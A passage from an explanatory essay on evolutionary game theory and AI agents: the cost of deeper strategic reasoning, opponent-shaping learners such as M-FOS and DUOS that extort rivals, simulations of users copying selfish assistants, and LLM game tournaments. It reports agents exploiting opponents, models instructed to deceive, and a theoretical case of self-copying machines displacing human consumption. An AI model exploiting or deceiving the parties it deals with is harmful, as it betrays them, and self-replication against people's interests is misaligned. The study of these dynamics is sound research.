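Lee and colleagues also ran tournaments against other learning methods. DUOS had the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. The rankings leave out matches between copies, but the payoff tables include them for DUOS and so show whether a rare rival could invade:

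| Game | DUOS earns from its own kind | Highest payoff of any rival against DUOS |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.93 | 2.76 |
| Chicken | 2.92 | 2.54 |
| Stag hunt | 3.79 | 3.57 |
| Matching pennies | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Coin collecting | 0.014 | 0.127 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt, DUOS is an ESS against every rival in the tournament, although it had trained only on the prisoner's dilemma before playing the other two. In matching pennies, one rival ties with it to two decimal places. In coin collecting, both M-FOS and Shaper could invade, and the rule DUOS learned hardly differed from ordinary reinforcement learning.

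Shapers trained only against naive learners did badly with each other. When M-FOS met Shaper in Chicken, both usually drove straight, and they earned 0.06 and 0.26 per round. Each would have earned 3 if both had swerved. Extortioners do not start cooperating just because they meet, and may need to keep training together before they cooperate.

DUOS could resist these rivals and still be vulnerable to others, so Lee and colleagues trained new opponents specifically to exploit it, added them to its training pool and repeated this six times. DUOS's exploitability in matching pennies fell from 0.376 to 0.144, while its tournament score in the prisoner's dilemma barely changed. Copies of DUOS earn nothing from each other in matching pennies, so any opponent that can still win something from DUOS could invade. But the trained opponents could see DUOS's current strategy before choosing their own,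 an advantage that rivals in a real population might not have.

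## What deeper reasoning costs when computation is cheap

Each round of training new opponents for DUOS takes computing time, and so does anticipating another agent's learning. In Stahl's model, only the rising cost of intelligence limits how deeply players reason. For software, that cost can keep falling, so selection might favor much deeper reasoning.

### When one more level pays

Under the replicator equation, level n grows relative to level n − 1 only if

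fₙ − fₙ₋₁ > cₙ − cₙ₋₁

Here f is a level's average payoff against the current population before subtracting c, the penalty per game for its reasoning. The levels can be best responses, orders of theory of mind or orders of learning awareness.

Suppose the nth level adds g·rⁿ to a player's payoff, where r is less than 1, and every level costs the same extra amount c. Levels then pay for themselves up to about

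n = log(g/c) / log(1/r)

With g at $1 and r at 1/2, the first level adds 50 cents per game, the second 25 cents and the third 12.5 cents. If each level costs 10 cents, the fourth is no longer worthwhile. The table shows how many levels pay as the cost falls:

| Cost of each level | r = 1/4 | r = 1/2 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| A thousand times less | 6 | 13 | 87 |
| A million times less | 11 | 23 | 152 |

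When r is 1/2, each thousandfold fall in cost adds ten levels. If computing prices fell tenfold every year, a thousandfold fall would take three years. But the ten levels added by the first such fall are together worth only 12.5 cents per game, compared with 87.5 cents for the first three levels. Selection for the last few of those ten would be so weak that chance could easily outweigh it.

### What an extra order costs

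The first difficulty is that deeper reasoning requires higher-order derivatives. LOLA, the order-1 method, needs second derivatives, and order 2 needs third derivatives. Foerster and colleagues could calculate these derivatives exactly in the prisoner's dilemma, but they warn that estimates from sampled games are usually very noisy.

Noise in the derivative estimates already matters at order 1. LOLA agents with exact derivatives earned −1.06 per round, and 81% of them learned tit-for-tat. When the derivatives were estimated from batches of 4,000 games, the agents earned −1.17 and 66% learned tit-for-tat. More computation can reduce the noise, but halving it takes four times as many games.

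Willi and colleagues avoided the ever higher derivatives by training neural networks to find mutually consistent updates directly, which never requires more than second derivatives. The computation goes into training the networks instead, which took up to 80,000 steps for matching pennies.

Simulating an opponent who simulates others can take much more computation. In the model by Devaine and colleagues, an order-k player keeps a separate model of every lower order, and those models contain their own models. An order-k player therefore simulates 2ᵏ − 1 opponents, which means one at order 1, three at order 2, 15 at order 4 and 1,023 at order 10. A level-k player simulates only one chain of k players.

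If each level costs twice as much as the one before, the limit becomes log(g/c) / log(2/r). When r is 1/2, a thousandfold fall in cost adds five levels instead of ten.

M-FOS learns from many matches instead of computing higher derivatives. In the simple games, Lu and colleagues trained it on batches of 4,096 matches, each lasting 100 opponent updates. A single batch contains 409,600 opponent updates, while LOLA accounts for only one upcoming update each time it adjusts its own behaviour. Meta-MAPG, an earlier method that also learned over several updates, could handle only seven.

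A company pays for training once and can then run many copies of the trained agent. Against LOLA opponents, M-FOS earned 0.36 more per round than another LOLA agent would. If training costs $10,000 and one point of payoff is worth one cent, the training pays for itself after about 2.8 million rounds. One agent playing 1,000 rounds a day would need over seven years to play that many, but 1,000 copies would need about three days. Running more copies does not reduce the costs that arise in every game, such as the cost of running a larger network.

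Finally, deeper reasoning takes longer. *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times* links the number of reasoning steps people take to how long they deliberate. Software is faster, but it must finish the order-1 calculation before starting order 2, so extra parallel processors help little. If each order takes 20 milliseconds, an order-10 agent needs 200 milliseconds and will lose a race to a rival that acts within 50.

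### Contests in which the gain does not shrink

The limit in the first table exists because each level is worth less than the one before. In a winner-take-all contest, each level can be worth as much as the last. Suppose two companies' bidding agents compete for a contract worth $100. The agent that reasons more deeply always wins, and equally deep agents each win half the time. If the agents are tied, a company that moves its agent up one level raises its expected income from $50 to $100, whether the tie is at level 1 or level 50.

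If each level costs $10, one more level always adds $40 to a company's profit against a rival at its own current level. The only limit is level 10, above which an agent would cost more than the contract is worth. If each level cost a thousandth as much, the limit would be level 10,000, and if computation were free, there would be no limit. The companies as a group gain nothing from the extra levels. Two level-4 agents still win half the contracts each, but each company's average profit is $10, compared with $50 if both had stayed at level 0.

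This argument depends on the deeper agent winning reliably. Suppose the first extra level raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75% against a level-0 rival, but the second raises it only to 62.5% against a level-1 rival, and so on. The gain then halves with each level, and the earlier formula applies again. Simulations by Devaine and colleagues and by de Weerd and colleagues give conflicting results on whether the gain has faded by order 4.

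### How people respond to higher stakes

People appear to reason further when more is at stake. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, modelled players who take another step only if its perceived value is at least its mental cost. Depth here is the number of best responses. A player with costs c(k) and values v(k) stops at the first step k for which

c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1)

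Players look only one step ahead because they do not know what they have not yet thought of. In *Strategic Thinking and Value of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2013) derived this calculation from more basic assumptions about how a player reasons, but they do not claim that people make it consciously.

Costs need not rise with every step. A player may work hard on the first few steps, then see the pattern and find the rest easy. Suppose the first four steps cost 1, 2, 4 and 5, later steps cost nothing, and every step has a perceived value of 3. The player stops after two steps. If all costs halve, none exceeds 3, and the player follows the reasoning to its end. A small fall in cost can therefore have a far larger effect than the formula with equal costs suggests.

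To test their model, Alaoui and Penta had 120 students in Barcelona play a version of the 11–20 game. A player who asked for exactly one token less than the other player received a bonus of either 20 or 80 tokens. Two players who made the same request each received 10 extra tokens, which makes 11 the best response to itself and so ends the chain of undercutting.

Quadrupling the bonus lowered the average request in every comparison. The request fell by 0.5 to 1.1 among students of maths and sciences or those with high scores in a reasoning test, and by 1.2 to 1.4 among humanities students or those with low scores. One step of reasoning lowers a request by 1, so this is roughly one extra step. Quadrupling every gain in the formula, with r at 1/2, would add two steps.

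The requests also depended on what students expected of others. With the smaller bonus, the first group asked for 17.3 on average when they faced each other and 17.7 when they faced the second group.

Even effortless reasoning has limited value against opponents who reason only a few steps. Asking for 11, the equilibrium request, earned the least in nearly all versions of the experiment, while the best request was 17 or 18. A player who could effortlessly follow the whole chain of reasoning would still have done best to predict the others' requests and ask for 17 or 18. In Alaoui and Penta's model, extra understanding never hurts because opponents cannot see it. In Heller's model, opponents can sometimes see a player's foresight, which then has a drawback even if it takes no effort.

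### Limits that money does not remove

More computation lets an agent simulate more games, but it does not provide more observations of a real opponent. Estimating a probability near one half to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 observations. An opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma may respond differently to each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. If both players cooperate in 90% of rounds, the other three outcomes are rare. Measuring the response to each that precisely could take over 11,000 rounds, and an opponent who is learning will probably have changed by then.

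In the coin game, LOLA agents had to infer each other's parameters from play, and Foerster and colleagues point out that different parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, rearranging the units within a layer of a neural network changes neither what the network does nor how it learns, so that ambiguity is harmless. But two networks that have made the same moves so far can still respond differently to the next update, and an agent cannot tell them apart through more computation without new evidence.

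M-FOS avoided this shortage because its designers could run the opponent's learning algorithm as often as they liked. Against an unknown rival, it would have to practise against a guess about how that rival learns. Reasoning errors can also accumulate from step to step, and more computation can correct slips in calculation but not a wrong starting assumption about the opponent.

Even accurate prediction gives no advantage if the extra level does not improve behaviour. In the published prisoner's dilemma results, order 2 could not start to spread among LOLA agents even without any penalty for the extra reasoning.

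Sometimes the levels converge. Willi and colleagues measured how far each order's update is from the correct one when both players use that order. In the prisoner's dilemma with small learning steps, this error fell from 0.002 at order 1 to 0.00000009 at order 4, but all the algorithms learned to defect. When the steps are as large as those that made the factories' updates diverge, more depth makes the predictions worse.

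Better predictions can also change who gains without changing the average. Willi and colleagues tested an ultimatum game in which the proposer could split $10 either equally or 8 to 2. With large steps, only agents with mutually consistent updates reliably settled on the equal split. An agent that plays both roles equally often averages $5 under either split, so selection would favor neither.

Extra computation can also go into the wrong calculation. Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS against an opponent that could see M-FOS's next strategy and used a thousand learning steps to find the best response. M-FOS still extorted this opponent and earned −0.71 per round. The game's payoffs imply that the opponent earned at most −1.58, well below the −1 each player earns from mutual cooperation. The opponent responded almost perfectly to each strategy but did not account for how its responses affected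 M-FOS's next strategy.

### One general strategy or many special ones

A more sophisticated strategy can also use fewer resources. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton (2022), compares two types of player who face several games. One type has a fixed action for each game. The other has a single set of preferences, including some concern for the other player's payoff, and uses it to work out the best response in every game.

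Their players each choose an amount. A player who chooses a while the other chooses b earns

a(κb + 1 − a)

Each player's contribution helps the other when κ is positive and harms the other when κ is negative. In a single game, any payoff penalty for working out best responses, however small, makes the fixed equilibrium action the only ESS, much as in Stahl's model.

When players face several games, the fixed type incurs a penalty for every separate action it stores, while the general type incurs one for a single set of preferences and a small one for working out best responses. Suppose players spend half their time in a game with κ at 0.5 and half in one with κ at −0.5. The payoff formula implies that the general type settles on valuing the other player's payoff about 15% as much as its own, and gets an average payoff of 0.309 before penalties. A newcomer with the best fixed action for each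 game would get about 0.0014 more. The general type therefore survives if the penalty for storing a second action is larger than that. This is consistent with the simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues, where a penalty of 0.0015 was enough for the general type to take over in every mixture of these two games they tried.

Lower computation costs can reverse this result. If the cost of storing an action fell a thousandfold, from 0.0015 to 0.0000015, fixed actions would again earn more than they cost. When storage was free, most simulated populations ended up playing the ordinary equilibrium of each game, which gives an average payoff of 0.302 in the example. Everyone would then earn slightly less than the general type did before costs.

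A greater variety of games would restore the general strategy's advantage. If tailored actions still brought 0.0014 more on average, a fixed type that faced more than about 930 additional games would again lose more by storing its actions than it gained from them.

DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties for complexity may look unrealistic. In the simulations where the general type took over, the penalty for storing one more action was at least 100 times the penalty for being able to work out best responses. They argue that a general decision procedure mostly has to be acquired only once, whereas a player has to learn each special rule and recognise when to use it. They also suggest that the model might apply to artificial agents, because training often penalises complex strategies. The general type in their model still reasons only about a partner whose preferences it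 already knows, so the advantage of generality supports the ability to work out best responses but not any particular number of further levels of reasoning.

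## Selection among AI agents in use

In the models described so far, a type of player spreads when it earns more than the others. AI agents spread when people choose them, when developers build more like them, or when training strengthens some of their behaviour. This table's entries are inferred from how companies build and sell such agents, because none of the studies below measured real users switching agents, developers copying them, or selection during training.

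| Source of selection | What spreads | Speed | Does payoff against other agents count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who switch | A model and the instructions a user gives it | Minutes for one user | Mainly in tasks such as bargaining or bidding |
| Developers who copy | Training methods and features | Probably months | Only through sales |
| Training | Changes that raised the training score | Many updates within one run | Only if the score comes from dealing with other agents |

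A user who switches models gets the new model's way of reasoning along with its behaviour, unlike a player in the 11–20 game who copies only another player's request. But users can judge only the results, and the results of an agent that plans holidays depend little on its ability to outwit others.

Training may have even less to do with which agents spread. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a common method that trains an AI model to give answers that human evaluators would probably score highly. It also describes a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes in which machines make either goods for people or copies of themselves. In that model, if nobody can perfectly tell ordinary machines from mutants that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero.

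### 512 users who copy each other

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated selection by users. Each of 512 users has an assistant based on one of three language models and tells it to be either collective or selfish. The models wrote the assistants' strategies in advance, first in plain language and then as programs, with 512 programs for each combination of model, instruction and game. The programs play 20 rounds of one of three games:

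- **Public goods:** Each player keeps 1 or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players.
- **Collective risk:** Each player keeps 1 or gives it up to help prevent a disaster. Everyone receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes.
- **Shared resource:** Each player takes a single or double harvest from a stock that regrows. If everyone takes double in the first round, nothing is left.

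The programs can see how many others cooperated in earlier rounds, but not which ones. In each generation, users play four games in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user i then picks another user j at random and copies j's model and instruction with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

Here π is a user's total payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, and β, the strength of selection, is 1. A user's model and instruction also each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random. Any user whose combination of the two has changed gets a new program written for the new combination.

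Selection is weak, since a user copies someone with an equal payoff half the time and someone whose payoff is 0.1 higher 52.5% of the time. Even so, a combination with a steady lead of 0.1 would grow from 1% to 99% of users in about 180 generations. Willis and colleagues ran each simulation for 2,000 generations and repeated it 100 times. They don't say how long a generation would last in reality.

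The table shows the average mix over the last 100 generations. Efficiency is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Model and instruction | Public goods, groups of 4 | Collective risk, groups of 4 | Shared resource, groups of 4 | Public goods, groups of 64 | Collective risk, groups of 64 | Shared resource, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
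| Claude Haiku 4.5, collective | 13% | 6% | 7% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, selfish | 24% | 31% | 1% | 8% | 5% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, collective | 17% | 4% | 43% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, selfish | 27% | 13% | 41% | 16% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, collective | 9% | 9% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, selfish | 9% | 38% | 2% | 65% | 80% | 29% |
| **All collective** | 40% | 18% | 56% | 11% | 9% | 19% |
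| **Efficiency** | 65% | 57% | 91% | 4% | 23% | 15% |

In groups of 64, more than 80% of users end up with selfish assistants in every game, and efficiency is low. Willis and colleagues suggest that collective assistants do better in groups of four because some of these groups happen to contain only collective members and earn a lot. The incentives also differ, since a player who contributes 1 to the public good gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

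Instructing an assistant to be selfish or collective does not reliably predict how it will behave. When Willis and colleagues raised the strength of selection (β) to 4 in the shared-resource game with groups of four, the share of collective assistants fell to 12%, yet efficiency rose to 94%. This was because Gemini's selfish programs had taken over, and they maintain the stock fairly well in small groups. In groups of 64, selfish assistants remained the majority at every strength of selection tested. Letting users play 16 games per generation instead of four also made little difference.

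The study shows that copying can favour exploitation, but not that it favours deeper reasoning. Of GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish programs for the public goods game, the one closest to the average defects in the first round and stops cooperating for good once fewer than half of the others have cooperated in two consecutive rounds. A group of its copies therefore never cooperates. The program profits from contributors without working out what anyone else is thinking. It also could not steer a particular opponent, because players are anonymous.

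Willis and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. They also assume that users know how well others are doing, which may be unrealistic.

### Tournaments of language models

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had models choose every move themselves. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in Ann and Bob's game. Six of these started with 24 players: two copies each of ten fixed strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google Gemini model. The language models knew the chance that a match would end after each round. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase the number of players of each type changed as follows:

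new number = old number × (F/F̄)²

F is the type's average score per move, and F̄ is the average of F across all types. Payne and Alloui-Cros rounded the results to whole players and kept the total at 24. The table shows three tournaments with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperates | OpenAI cooperates | Gemini players at the end | OpenAI players at the end | Most successful fixed strategy |
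|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian, 7 players |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 | None, all still at 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 | Suspicious tit-for-tat, 8 players |

The Bayesian player estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best response. With this single step of modelling, it did better than either language model in the long matches.

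Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret the lack of change at 25% as a balance between cooperative and exploitative strategies. Rounding could also explain it, because a type with two players gains a third only if its score is about 12% above average and loses one only if its score is about 13% below average, so smaller differences had no effect.

Gemini was right to defect when each round had a 75% chance of being the last. With these payoffs, the threat of future defection can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. None of the ten fixed strategies always defected, but one that did would have played almost exactly like Gemini and presumably done about as well, like the lucky simple players in Stahl's model.

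The seventh tournament added Claude 3 Haiku and dropped all the fixed strategies except the Bayesian and random players. It started with four players of each type and ended with six Gemini, six Bayesian, five Claude and three OpenAI players. All three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences in the final numbers may be due to chance.

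### How deeply current models reason

Language models can adjust their depth of reasoning to the opponents described in the prompt. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave 28 models a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player picks 33, level 2 picks 22, level 3 picks 15, and the equilibrium is 0. When the prompt described the opponents as humans, 21 of the models typically picked about 20. When the prompt described the opponents as AI models, those 21 picked much lower numbers, and 12 of them typically picked 0.

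Kim calls this self-awareness, but it only requires a belief that AI models pick low numbers. The game is also famous, so the models may have reproduced answers from their training data.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, therefore used one new game and three modified ones in which almost every level up to 10 has its own best choice. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models either read a description of the opponent's level or had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past choices. The table gives the range of correct choices across the four models, using the least random opponents for the second test:

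| Game | Opponent's level described | Level inferred from past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring version of the 11–20 game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losing bidders also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game, in which two players claim shares of a sum | 49–88% | 1–3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game when it read a description, mostly because it stopped one step short at higher levels. It rarely made mistakes in the individual steps. For these models, carrying out ten steps of reasoning was easier than finding out how many steps to take.

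When the models had to infer the level of an opponent who did not reason, they reasoned several steps too far. In the modified 11–20 game, players receive the amount they request, from 50 to 70, plus a bonus of 24 if they ask for exactly two less than the other player. Against an opponent who asks for 70, a level-1 request of 68 earns 92, while a level-4 request of 62 earns 62. That is less than the 70 a player would get without reasoning, so selection would work against the extra steps.

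In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 inferred its opponents' depth of reasoning better than people did. It played 40-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, with neutral letters in place of the usual names, against programs at levels 0, 1 and 2. It scored higher than people against all three, and its score rose with the opponent's level. Its choices suggested it usually reasoned one level above its opponent. People and a DeepSeek model clearly did so only against level 0. The study used models available in 2025 and did not test opponents above level 2.

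How deeply a model reasons about its opponent can also depend on the prompt. In another game, Sohail and colleagues asked three models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. All three earned more, and GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 0.37 to 0.56 per round, about the same as people's.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found no such flexibility in older Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters. In a ten-round public goods game, people gradually contribute less, but these models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models kept contributing even in the final round, which the prompt had announced. Teo concludes that a model's size fixes its level of reasoning, but the GPT-5 results suggest this does not hold for newer models.

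### What one agent can see of another

In Heller's model, the mix of short and long foresight depends on how often players recognise each other's foresight. Nobody appears to have measured how often AI agents do this, but some related abilities are known.

Agents can read each other's programs if their owners share the code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 prisoner's dilemma programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. In a separate experiment, models wrote programs to play against each other and could read the opponent's previous program. Models instructed to deceive did not earn substantially more than their opponents. The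 experiment had no version with hidden code, so it is unclear whether visibility was the reason.

Most AI agents run on neural networks, and reading a network's parameters would not reveal its plans the way reading a short program can. However, *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that language models can identify a partner's model family, most reliably when it is their own, and adapt to it. But the same model can reason for a short or a long time and follow different instructions, so its family is only a rough guide to how deeply it reasons.

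An agent also needs to know how deeply the rest of the population reasons. Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*, study agents who mostly see others close to their own level, as on a leaderboard that shows only nearby ranks. A level-k agent gives each lower level h a weight proportional to

p^(k−h) f(h)

Here f(h) is the true share of level h, and p is greater than 0 and at most 1. Agents judge the mix of lower levels correctly when p is 1, and overestimate how deeply others reason when p is smaller.

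Suppose agents play the two-thirds game and reason 1.5 steps on average, and their levels follow a Poisson distribution, as in the usual cognitive hierarchy model. If p is 1, the deepest agents come closest to the winning number. If p is 0.5, the winning number is 21.6. Level 3 comes closest by picking 20.6, while level 6 picks 16.3, which is further off than level 2's 25. The deepest agents reason correctly, but from a wrong belief about the other agents' levels. Under selection, they would become less common relative to level 3 even if deeper reasoning took no extra resources.

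### Reasons to expect ever deeper shaping

Agents that bargain or bid for their owners compete directly, and an agent that outthinks its rival can earn more, as the language-model shapers of Garcia Segura and colleagues did. If owners switched to whichever agents earned most, such shapers would spread. Falling computing costs would make further steps of reasoning affordable.

Shaping works only on an opponent that changes in response. Many language models keep the same parameters while people use them, but GPT-5 adapted to its opponents within 40 rounds. Another agent might be able to steer that adaptation, much as the agents trained by Weis and colleagues learned to exploit opponents that adapted within a game. This has not been tested against GPT-5.

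AI agents regularly face new tasks and partners, so fixed responses would often fail. This novelty could also help deeper reasoners, although in Robalino and Robson's model it favours learning what others want rather than adding further levels of reasoning.

AI agents are easy to copy. A user can adopt a better prompt in minutes, and a company can run thousands of copies of a new model at once. Fast copying would spread a better method sooner, but it would also shorten the method's advantage, because rivals would soon use it too. Selection would continue towards greater depth only if the next step still gave an advantage over rivals using that method.

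### Reasons to expect a limit

Competition between owners can favour stubborn agents over ones that reason more deeply. Hadfield and Koh note that owners may be able to choose their agents' preferences quite freely before bargaining starts. Suppose two agents are dividing $100 and one refuses to accept less than $70. If the other agent recognises this, it does best to accept $30. The stubborn agent needs no model of its opponent, and deeper reasoning would not help the other agent. If both owners choose stubborn agents, they reach no deal and get nothing, which is the kind of race to the bottom Hadfield and Koh warn about.

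As a successful agent spreads, it also meets its own copies more often. Low payoffs between copies limit exploitation only if some alternative does better among those copies. Extortioners earn little from each other, and pavlov does better among them. In the 512-user study, selfish assistants in large groups also earned little from each other, but they still prevailed because a cooperative newcomer would have done even worse among them. Pavlov can respond to one particular opponent, which is impossible in an anonymous group of 64.

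Resistance to shaping may also spread. If most agents resisted shaping, as unbending strategies resist extortion, learning to shape them would bring little benefit. No study has tested whether users or developers would choose resistant agents over more exploitative ones.

People might also refuse to deal with exploitative agents. If such an agent earns $4 per deal and a fair one earns $3, the exploitative agent earns less overall once more than a quarter of potential partners turn it away. Until then, its user benefits from the exploitation and has no reason to switch. Enough of the people it exploits must therefore notice and have someone else to deal with.

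Players could not refuse a partner in either the 512-user study or the language-model tournaments. Willis and colleagues suggest reputation systems as one way to support cooperation among large numbers of agents, but have not tested this.
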